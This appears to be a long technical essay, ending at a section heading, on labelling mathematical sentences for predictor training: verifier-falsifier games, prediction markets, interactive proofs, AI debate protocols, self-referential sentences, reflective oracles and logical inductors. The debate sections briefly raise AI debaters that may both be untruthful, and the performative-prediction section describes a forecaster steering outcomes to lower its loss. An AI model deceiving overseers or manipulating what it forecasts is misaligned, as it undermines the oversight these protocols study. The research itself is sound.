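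Christiano and colleagues reply that a reasonable person would also consider how the arguments were chosen. If we know that the nine proofs cover every digit of 5 or more, the remaining digits must be between 0 and 4 and should average about 2. The estimate is then 60 + 22 = 82, much closer to the truth. But a heuristic estimator's only input is the arguments, so it cannot make this correction by itself. A fixed selection rule, such as proving the value of every third digit, avoids the problem here too.

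Giving a heuristic estimator more arguments does not always improve its estimate. Suppose each f(n) is 1 or −1 with no pattern. The infinite sum of f(n)/n^(2/3) then almost surely has a finite value, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has already been given, someone can raise its estimate as far as they like by supplying only positive terms, and someone else can then bring it back down by supplying only negative ones.

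Letting two opposing debaters take turns doesn't solve this either. Suppose instead that f(n) is 2 a third of the time and −1 the rest of the time, which still averages to 0. One debater always reveals the next positive term, and the other always reveals the next negative term. The positive terms are rarer, so they come later in the sum, but they are twice as large, and each still outweighs the negative term revealed in reply. The estimate therefore rises without limit.

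Christiano and colleagues think these failures may be limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums. They would be very surprised, for example, if any valid argument greatly changed the estimate for the number of twin primes below a given limit. They accept that their open problem would have no solution if selective arguments could also prevent convergence for ordinary quantities.

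## Labels from a game between a verifier and a falsifier

A heuristic estimate depends on which arguments the dataset builder supplies. The builder could instead let two players with opposite interests argue about a sentence until only a calculation remains, and use its result as the label.

### Hintikka's game

In a game devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, a verifier defends a sentence and a falsifier attacks it. They go through the quantifiers from left to right, with the verifier choosing a number for each "some x" and the falsifier choosing one for each "every x". When no unbounded quantifiers are left, a program computes whether the remaining statement is true. The verifier wins if it is.

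For the twin prime conjecture, the falsifier names a bound, such as 1,000, and the verifier must name a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. The number 1,019 wins, because 1,021 is prime too. For the false sentence "some x is at least as large as every y", the verifier has to name x first, and the falsifier wins by naming x + 1. (Checking this sentence in finite windows makes it look true every time.)

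A sentence is true exactly when the verifier has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that beats every opponent. If the sentence is true, the verifier can always choose a number that leaves a true sentence, and the falsifier's choices cannot make it false. If it is false, the falsifier can keep it false in the same way. Berardi (2014), in *A 4-hours Course in Recursive Game Theory for Classical Arithmetic*, mentions the objection that this only restates the usual definition of truth, since the players need to know which instances are true.

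A builder can observe only individual plays, whose results depend on the players' abilities. If the falsifier names a 100-digit bound in the game for the twin prime conjecture, a laptop playing as the verifier would quickly find a pair above it, because heuristically about one in 40,000 numbers of that size starts a pair. If the bound has a billion digits, the verifier would have to search through about 4 × 10^18 numbers, and would lose even if the conjecture is true. A predictor trained on such results would learn how often this verifier beats this falsifier.

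### Strategies that a program can follow

Suppose we ignore running time but require each strategy to be computable. If the twin prime conjecture is true, a program that searches for the next pair always wins as the verifier. If it is false, a program that always names one particular bound wins as the falsifier, although nobody knows which bound. For every Π2 sentence, the same argument shows that one side has a computable winning strategy.

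This fails one level higher. Consider the sentence "for every program x there is a number y such that, for every z, if x stops within z steps, it stops within y steps". It is true, because y can be the number of steps x takes to stop, or any number if x never stops. PA proves it by considering these two cases. But a computable winning strategy for the verifier would have to calculate, for every program, how long to wait before concluding that it never stops, and no program can do this. The falsifier has no winning strategy, because the sentence is true.

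Constructive mathematicians accept a claim that something exists only if its proof gives a way to find it. Coquand (2009) explains in *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic* that a constructive proof of a sentence can be seen as a winning strategy for the verifier. Requiring computable strategies therefore replaces ordinary truth with constructive truth, and the sentence about stopping times is not constructively true.

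Coquand changes the game so that the verifier can take back moves, as long as the play eventually ends. In the example, the falsifier names a program and the verifier answers y = 0. If the falsifier then names a z such that the program stops within z steps, the verifier changes y to z and wins. Berardi states that, under this rule, the verifier has a computable winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true.

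The rule does not provide labels, because no program can recognise all the strategies that always win. A single win is also weak evidence because, as Berardi points out, the verifier can win with a wrong number if the falsifier fails to find the counterexample. Berardi and Yamagata's *A sequent calculus for Limit Computable Mathematics* relates games with a limited form of retraction to the part of mathematics in which people can compute answers in the limit.

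### A market in games

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turn the game into a market where the price of a sentence is what traders pay to play the verifier's side. A share pays $1 if the verifier wins and nothing otherwise. For example, a trader might pay 60 cents for a share in the twin prime conjecture. If an opponent then gives the bound 1,000 and the trader answers 1,019, the trader wins $1 and makes a profit of 40 cents.

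Players may choose finite sets instead of single numbers. If the verifier chooses {3, 8, 20} for "some x has P", the game continues with "3, 8 or 20 has P". If the falsifier chooses the same set for "every x has P", it continues with "3, 8 and 20 all have P". This lets players hedge, but it does not help with the sentence about stopping times, because the largest number in the verifier's set would still have to be a long enough wait.

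Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no trader can gain unlimited cash while risking only a limited amount, and that every price converges. They also state that the price converges to 1 if some computable verifier beats every computable falsifier, and to 0 if some computable falsifier beats every computable verifier.

The last result cannot be right as stated if a program computes the prices. One side has a computable winning strategy for every Π2 sentence, so the prices would converge to the truth for all of these sentences, which no program can achieve even with unlimited revisions.

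The gap seems to be that players may pass while they work out a move, and nothing forces them to stop. Suppose a share in "some x is at least as large as every y" costs 40 cents. A trader who bets against it pays 60 cents and would win as soon as the verifier named a number, but the verifier can pass forever. The bet then never pays out, and the trader eventually runs out of money for more bets, so the price need not fall to 0.

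A deadline for each move would end such plays, but the price would then also depend on which side can compute its moves in time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recognise a similar problem in practical markets, where one side's player may cost more to run. They suggest trading players separately and adjusting the price of the sentence for the players' cost. *Ptarithmetic* includes a time limit in its definition of truth. Its formulas represent interactive problems, and a formula is "true" if a polynomial-time program can solve the problem.

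Even if the convergence result could be repaired, it would not cover sentences for which neither side has a computable winning strategy, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge. It would therefore not constrain the price of the sentence about stopping times, whereas a logical inductor based on PA must price that sentence at 1 in the limit because PA proves it.

### Checking a long computation with one prover

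Every finite computation has a definite result, but the builder may lack the resources to run it. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak judge that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the judge of a true claim, but the judge will almost always reject a false claim, whatever the prover does.

For example, suppose the claim is that a logical formula with 40 variables has no solution. There are about a trillion ways to make the variables true or false. The prover and judge first turn the formula into a polynomial g that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other assignment of 0s and 1s. They do all the arithmetic modulo a very large prime. The prover claims that the sum of g over all assignments is 0, and they proceed as follows:

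- The prover sends a polynomial s in the first variable, which should be the sum of g over all values of the other variables.
- The judge checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total.
- The judge picks a random number r, and s(r) becomes the claimed total for the remaining 39 variables.

If the original total is false, a prover who passes the check must have sent a wrong polynomial. A wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few points, so the claim about s(r) is almost certainly false too. After 40 rounds, the judge calculates g at one point and compares the result with the last claim.

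Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs work for every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. But someone still has to do the prover's computation. If the prover fails to convince the judge, the builder should leave the sentence unlabelled, because the claim may be true and the prover too weak to show it.

### Debate between two provers

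In a debate, two provers argue for opposite answers. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs 1 after T steps. She writes down every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to bound how much the judge must read. For a circuit of about a trillion (2^40) simple logical operations, 43 bits are enough. Bob needs 40 bits to identify an operation, and the other three are its claimed output and two inputs.

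Debate resembles Hintikka's game because each side must have an answer to every move by the other. However, the moves in debate are finite strings rather than arbitrary numbers, so the game has a fixed maximum length.

The 43-bit result allows both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, show that the honest debater needs little more time than the computation itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. Their protocols also allow the computation to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. With constant factors left out, the costs are:

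| Claim | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| T steps using memory S | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| T steps, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |
| A supplied solution that takes T steps to check, with cross-examination | T | l log T | a fixed number |
| T steps with random answers from the black box, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

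Here l is the length of a question to the black box. Cross-examination lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and question separate copies of each debater. K measures how much the result can change when the black box's probabilities change slightly. In the last row, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors rarer.

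These protocols cover computations that a person could check by reading every step, given enough time. The label also depends on one debater being honest and able to do the work. If Alice makes a mistake and Bob misses it, the builder records a wrong label, whereas a failed interactive proof usually leaves the sentence unlabeled.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate between two AI models because the models may not be equally capable and may both be untruthful. They construct single-prover proofs for computations that use a black box, provided that either a small share of wrong answers from the black box cannot change the result or its answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

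Their objection is especially strong for formal mathematics. Determining what a program outputs requires no black box, so a classical interactive proof with one prover is enough. A black box becomes relevant when someone has to judge whether a formal sentence matches a problem written in prose.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Many debate protocols save work by having Alice split a claim into smaller claims, from which Bob chooses one to challenge. This can mislabel a simple sentence such as "x is prime". Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Alice says that x is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to show that x is composite, but he cannot tell which interval contains a factor, so he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

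In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's task so that he assigns probabilities to the smaller claims. Alice must then find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If exactly one of q intervals contains a factor, Bob can give each interval a probability of 1/q. Unless Alice knows where the factor is, she cannot reliably show that Bob is wrong.

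The paper proves that if the debaters reach a suitable equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, for a chosen error ε. One condition is that Alice can almost always answer all the smaller claims correctly. Another is that her argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim changes its truth value with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

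Mathematical proofs are a bad case for this method because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. If a conclusion needs all q smaller claims, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, fails, then each claim fails with probability 1/q but the conclusion always fails. So ρ is q, its largest possible value. If Alice repeatedly splits a proof of T steps in half, then q = 2 and an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only about 1/(2T). To keep a dishonest Alice's extra reward well below this, the theorem's compute budget for Bob must grow at least as fast as T², which is more than he would need to check every step.

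The method saves work when a conclusion has plentiful evidence. For example, if two thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. Bob can win against an argument that is correct but unstable by giving low probabilities to its smaller claims, so Alice's defeat does not show that the argument is wrong.

### Self-play in a game about consistency

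In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) proposes a game about which descriptions of a world are consistent. A program would learn probabilities for these descriptions by playing against itself, as programs have done for Go and chess, and then use the probabilities to find proofs.

The descriptions come from Hintikka's distributive normal forms. For a chosen set of relations and a limit on nested quantifiers, these forms list every possible kind of world, and a sentence is equivalent to saying that the world is one of certain kinds. Huang requires players to keep the probability of a description above 0 until they show it is inconsistent. A player who follows this rule can never become certain of an independent sentence, because some consistent descriptions make it true and others make it false.

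The number of descriptions grows extremely fast. Huang's example has one relation, "x is less than y", and two nested quantifiers:

- An object either is or is not less than itself, which gives 2 cases.
- A second object can relate to the first and to itself in 8 ways, and each of these kinds of second object may or may not exist, which gives 2^8 = 256 cases.
- Together these give 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of object.
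- Each kind may or may not exist, so there are 2^512, or about 10^154, kinds of world.

No computer could store a separate probability for each of them, so Huang presents the proposal as a thought experiment and did not implement the game. He suggests saving memory by treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable, but the program could then not prove some theorems.

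## Sentences about the predictor's own outputs

In a game between a verifier and a falsifier, the players' skill affects the label but not whether the sentence is true. But when a sentence is about the predictor, the predictor's output can make it true or false. The hardest case is a sentence S that is equivalent to "the predictor's output for S is below 1/2".

### How a sentence can refer to itself

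S can contain a description that only S fits, though it can't contain a complete copy of itself. Gödel's method for writing such sentences, diagonalisation, gives every formula a code number. If a formula has a gap x for a number, filling the gap with the formula's own code number produces a sentence called its self-substitution. For example, if "x is even" has the code number 52, its self-substitution is "52 is even".

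Now take the formula "the predictor's output for the self-substitution of formula x is below 1/2", and suppose its code number is 1,000. Its self-substitution is:

"the predictor's output for the self-substitution of formula 1,000 is below 1/2"

This sentence is about the self-substitution of formula 1,000, which is the sentence itself. Arithmetic can express this sentence because a program can compute both the self-substitution and the predictor's output. By the diagonal lemma, the same construction works for any property that arithmetic can express.

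### Training on a label that flips

If the output q is below 1/2, S is true and its label is 1. Otherwise S is false and its label is 0. Every confident output is therefore wrong, and the log loss is lowest at q = 1/2.

A very simple predictor shows what training does. It stores one number z for S and outputs q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of log loss with respect to z is q − y, where y is the label, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.5 replaces z with

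z + 0.5 × (y − q)

Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and the builder recalculates the label before every step.

| Steps taken | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 1 |

The label is 0 until the output drops below 1/2, and from then on it flips at every step. In the long run the output alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. With a learning rate of 0.05, it alternates between about 0.497 and 0.503, but still never settles.

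With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 1/2, the output hovers around 0.8. A step from just below the threshold raises z by about 0.2 times the learning rate, and a step from just above lowers it by about 0.8 times the learning rate. It takes four upward steps to undo one downward step, so about 80% of the labels are 1. The output therefore matches the fraction of labels that are 1, as it does for an ordinary group of sentences, although here the output also determines the label.

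### A sentence that agrees with any confident answer

Now let the sentence be "the predictor's output for this sentence is at least 1/2". An output of 0.99 makes it true and an output of 0.01 makes it false, so both forecasts are good. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* calls sentences of this type truth-tellers.

Training on a truth-teller pushes the output away from 1/2. Ten steps at the first learning rate raise an output of 0.6 to about 0.85 and lower an output of 0.4 to about 0.15. If training continues, the loss approaches 0 in both cases. Two predictors that differ only in their starting values can therefore end up with opposite answers, each correct about its own output, so a low loss on a truth-teller shows only that training has converged.

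Löb's theorem settles the corresponding sentence about proofs. If a sentence is equivalent in PA to "PA proves this sentence", then PA proves it, so a builder who labels by provability would label it 1.

### Which predictor the sentence describes

Once training has ended and the predictor is fixed, S has an ordinary label, which the builder can find by running the predictor. The same calculation gives a proof in PA that the label is right. The fixed predictor's output for S is on the wrong side of 1/2, but a second predictor can easily learn the label because its own outputs don't change the label.

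The problem arises when the builder calculates the label from the predictor being trained. Fixing the label in advance does not help if S describes the predictor that will exist at the end of training. If the builder gives S the label 0 and the network learns it, the final output is near 0, which makes S true and the label wrong. A label of 1 fails in the same way. With a soft label of 0.5, the final output is close to 1/2, and whether it falls above or below depends on tiny details of the training run.

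A builder can avoid these problems by using only sentences about a saved copy of the predictor. That is enough for a training set, but it leaves open what probability a reasoner should give to a sentence about its own current beliefs. Three formal theories answer this question.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

Tarski's theorem shows that no language as expressive as arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. If P(φ) is the probability of a sentence φ, and P('φ') is the expression for that probability inside the language, the two should agree as closely as possible.

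P cannot meet the obvious requirement that P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b if and only if P is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why. Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then P is certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P is certain of "P('G') < 1", so by the other half of the requirement P(G) is below 1, which is also a contradiction.

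The four authors keep only one direction. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

If P(φ) = 0.42, for example, P assigns probability 1 to the sentences "P(φ) is between 0.41 and 0.43" and "P(φ) is between 0.4199 and 0.4201", but not necessarily to "P(φ) is exactly 0.42".

This determines the probability of a liar sentence. Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3".

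- If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain of this and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The last case produces no contradiction, because the principle makes P certain only about intervals that extend on both sides of 0.3. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by one of the four authors, describes the result as about a 30% chance that the value is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, a and b could both be 0.3. P would then be certain that the value is exactly 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) would be 0.

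Strict inequalities are also needed to prove that such a P exists. For each probability function P, let f(P) be the set of probability functions that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P('φ') < b" about P. The proof must find a P that belongs to f(P). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem provides one if several conditions hold. One is that if P₁, P₂, … approach P, and functions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P). If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Pₙ(φ) for all large n. Each such Qₙ is therefore certain of the inequality, and so is Q. With ≤ this step fails, because P(φ) could equal b while every Pₙ(φ) is slightly above b.

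One drawback is that P can be wrong about the exact values of its own probabilities. When the threshold in G is 1, P assigns probability 1 to G and also probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1. A reply to the post compares this to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two rounded numbers being exactly equal. That is a fair defence for most purposes, but the walkthrough points out that P also cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that it satisfies the reflection principle in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* concerns a stronger limit of the same type.

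*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from the principle that whoever is certain of a sentence is certain of being certain. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1", and assume that everything provable has probability 1. If λ had probability 1, the principle would make it certain that λ has probability 1, and therefore that λ is false. So λ does not have probability 1. But this argument proves λ, so λ must have probability 1. *How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach, in which some sentences have only a range of probabilities, so a builder would still have to pick a label from the range.

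The existence proof does not show how to find P. If the base theory includes PA, no program can compute P, because P obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem of the base theory probability 1. By the principle, 0.3 is the right soft label for this G, but the principle does not show how to label other sentences.

### Reflective oracles

The second theory is about programs rather than sentences. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions from a program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can flip coins and ask an oracle questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. For programs that always stop with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

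- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, including at random.

The liar program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the rules require x = 1. If x is above 1/2, they require x = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so x must be 1/2, and every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. If the threshold in the query is 0.8 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

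Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, again using a version of Kakutani's theorem. In the liar example, the required answer jumps from 1 to 0 as x passes 1/2, and a graph with this jump can miss the line where the required answer equals x. Allowing every answer between 0 and 1 at the jump fills the gap, so the graph must cross the line. The full proof does this for all programs and questions at once.

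Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that some reflective oracles are limit computable. At stage k, their procedure considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). There are finitely many such tables, and the procedure runs each program for k steps to check whether a table already violates the conditions for a reflective oracle. It extends a table that has passed so far and backtracks when every extension fails. A reflective oracle exists and its rounded tables never fail, so the search converges to a full set of answers.

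No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1, a liar program could calculate that probability for the question about its own output, then output 1 if the result was at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This program would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to predict its output correctly, but the program always outputs the opposite of the prediction. The liar program in the earlier example receives only a random answer, which can differ between queries, and not the probability itself.

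Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with a limit computable oracle. A program that can solve the halting problem can also approximate any limit computable number to any chosen accuracy, so it could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. This fits with the fact that, when a program may run forever, the oracle can count the missing probability towards either output, so its answer may not be enough to tell whether the program stops.

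A reflective oracle would turn the liar program's output into a random label that equals 1 with probability 0.5, and a predictor's best output would be 0.5. But these oracles only answer questions about what programs output, so they do not label the twin prime conjecture.

### Paradox resistance

Logical inductors are markets that no efficient trader can exploit, and they need no oracle. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The price of χₙ on day n then converges to p as n grows, by the paradox resistance theorem.

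Suppose p is 0.8. If the price on day n is 75 cents, χₙ is true, so a trader who buys a share gains 25 cents. If the price is 85 cents, χₙ is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 85 cents. The result becomes known once someone calculates the price on day n. If the price were at least 5 cents away from 80 on infinitely many days, a trader could wait for each result before betting again and make an unlimited profit at limited risk. This is harder when the price is closer to 80 cents, because traders' orders cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at the threshold.

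Each χₙ still has a definite label, because its price on day n is a particular number, and after that day the market can learn which side of 0.8 the price was on. Over many days, the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. The market resembles the simple predictor that hovered around its threshold, except that it prices a new sentence each day and the distance between that price and the threshold shrinks to 0.

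Logical inductors also become accurate about their own probabilities. If the probability that an inductor assigns to a sentence on day n is inside an interval by more than a small margin, then on the same day it assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that this probability is inside the interval. The margin and the distance from 1 both shrink to 0 as n grows. This is an approximate version of the reflection principle, and a program can achieve it.

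| Theory | Result for "my probability is below p" | What it gives up | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection principle | exactly p | exact self-knowledge | no |
| Reflective oracle | 1 with probability p | deterministic answers | only in the limit, for some oracles |
| Logical inductor | approaches p | certainty at any finite time | yes |

All three theories agree on p, and the main choice is where to allow some imprecision.

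### Predictors inside the world they predict

A Bayesian predictor can usually learn how a process works only if it gives the true process a positive probability from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the process includes the predictor. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response is another strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider copying the other's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set that contains all computable strategies and the relevant best responses.

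*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to predictors that forecast their own actions and observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the predictor. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, and the forecasts then converge to the true probabilities even if other agents are learning at the same time. No computer could run these idealised agents exactly.

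Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that reads a sequence of bits and forecasts each one before seeing it. The predictor combines all hypotheses that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. Because the predictor is itself such a program, any hypothesis that someone computes from its forecasts is also in the mixture. If K is the length in bits of the instructions for building the hypothesis from the forecasts, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most

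(K + C) × ln 2

where C is a constant. For instructions of 100 bits, this is about 69 plus a constant, however long the sequence is.

The bound makes the predictor calibrated on every sequence, including one chosen to defeat it. If its forecasts near 0.3 were persistently too low, a hypothesis that raised them slightly would gain an unlimited advantage, which the bound rules out. Suppose each bit is 1 exactly when its forecast is below 1/2. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.4, all of those bits would be 1, and the average error on them would stay far from 0. So only finitely many forecasts can be below 0.4. The same argument works for any other number below 1/2, and a matching argument works for high forecasts, so the forecasts converge to 1/2.

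Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which uses no reflective oracle, can fail when the data depend on its forecasts. Kusum describes a sequence by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane in which every second bit repeats the one before. They chose the other bits using the predictor's forecasts, so the predictor never consistently assigns high probability to the repeated bits. The reflective predictor does learn this pattern. But Kusum's results assume that the predictor is given each answer before making its next forecast, and a builder cannot supply the answers to open conjectures.

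### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also influence its label without logical self-reference. Publishing a probability for Goldbach's conjecture can affect whether anyone works on it, and therefore whether a label arrives, although it cannot change whether the conjecture is true. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020.

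Suppose a conjecture attracts researchers when a predictor publishes a forecast that it will be settled within ten years, so that a forecast of q makes the actual chance 0.2 + 0.5q. A forecast of 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.65. If the builder retrains the predictor on many such cases, it will output 0.65, which changes the chance to 0.525. With repeated retraining, the forecasts converge to 0.4, where the forecast equals the chance. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point.

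They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the forecast and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. With the Brier score and a single forecast, retraining converges if any change in the forecast changes the average label by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. Here the fraction is a half. The liar sentence violates this condition because an arbitrarily small increase in the forecast across 1/2 flips the label from 1 to 0. If the builder retrains fully each time, the output alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

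A stable forecast need not have the lowest loss. In the example, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 0 discourages researchers and lowers the chance to 0.2. It is less accurate about the chance it produces, but its expected score is lower, at 0.2. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Ordinary training treats each label as fixed and moves the forecast towards 0.4, but a method that also rewarded the predictor for its influence on the labels would move the forecast towards 0.

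## What a network learns about sentences that had no label

Most labelling methods leave some sentences without a label, but a trained network still outputs a number for each of them. The training labels influence that number but don't fully determine it, so a builder has to test the network to find out what the number means.

### Why the labels do not determine the other outputs

The underdetermination argument has three premises:

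- The training set contains finitely many labelled sentences.
- The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for those sentences.
- For any function that fits the labels, other functions fit them equally well and give different outputs for unlabelled sentences.

For any fit to the labelled sentences, there are 2^1,000 ways to assign outputs of 0 or 1 to 1,000 unlabelled ones. All of them have the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and the choice of which sentences to label.

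*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar loss. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on new kinds of data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions elsewhere.

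A spam filter also classifies emails that had no label, but people can check its answers by reading a sample of those emails. Nobody can do this for the sentences that the builder could not settle. A test on held-back labelled sentences has the same selection bias as the training set.

A network uses the same weights for every sentence, so fitting the labelled sentences also changes its outputs for the unlabelled ones. Those outputs are therefore not necessarily arbitrary, but how training changes them is an empirical question.

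### Five things the network may have learned

Suppose a builder labels sentences by a limited proof search in PA and drops the unsettled ones. The trained network could be approximating any of these:

- **Truth:** whether the sentence holds in the standard model.
- **Provability:** whether PA proves the sentence.
- **Provability within the budget:** whether the builder's search would find a proof.
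- **Mathematicians' confidence:** the probability that a well-informed mathematician would give.
- **Surface resemblance:** how much the sentence looks like the theorems in the training set.

Truth, provability and provability within the budget fit every training label. Confidence and resemblance may fit nearly as well. If the builder instead counts unsettled sentences as false, only provability within the budget is sure to fit every label.

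The candidates disagree about the consistency of PA and about the sentence S, which states that PA has no proof of S with fewer than 10^100 symbols. S is true and provable in PA, but every proof is too long to write down.

| What the network learned | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent | S | not S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provability within the budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
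| Mathematicians' confidence | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Surface resemblance | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording |

No network can match truth or provability everywhere, even if it is allowed to decline some questions. A program that always stops cannot answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every refutable sentence. The self-referential argument that no program can print a completion of PA also works for a program that may abstain, with the sentence "the program does not answer yes to this sentence".

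Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, derives the same limit from a classical theorem and describes it as a trade-off. A program can avoid wrong answers by abstaining, but it must then abstain on some sentences that the theory settles. The limit does not apply to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. For PA, "the network learned truth" can mean only that its outputs match truth more closely than they match the other candidates on the sentences tested.

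### A test that separates the candidates

The network may have learned to predict whether a sentence is provable, or only whether it is provable within the original search budget. To test this, the builder can take sentences that the original search left unsettled and prove some of them with a much larger budget. High outputs for these theorems would be evidence against the network having learned only provability within the original budget.

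Testing whether a network has learned truth or provability in PA requires sentences that are independent of PA but provable in set theory. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats these sentences as true. A network that has learned truth should give them high outputs and their negations low ones, while one that has learned provability should give low outputs to both.

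A language model has probably read that PA is consistent, so the builder needs less familiar examples. The builder could write a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, disguise its code, and ask whether the program runs forever. A second program could search a theory that looks similar but has a hidden contradiction. A network that tracks truth would output 1 for the first program and 0 for the second, while one that tracks provability in PA would output 0 for both. A network that relies on surface resemblance would give both programs similar outputs, whether high or low. Two low outputs would therefore fit either provability or resemblance, so the builder also needs pairs of ordinary sentences in which a small edit turns a theorem into a falsehood.

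Recent conjectures may include many false statements that mathematicians are confident in, since people usually believe the conjectures they publish. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to OpenAI models, which proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another run of the same model accepted 84% of these proposals, but no experts checked them.

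Some of the counterexamples work only because the statement omits a condition. One, to a conjecture in number theory, is the trivial group, which has only one element. In such cases the statement as printed is false, although the conjecture its author intended may be true. A builder should remove these cases before treating a low output as evidence that the network has learned truth.

### Adding the outputs for a sentence and its negation

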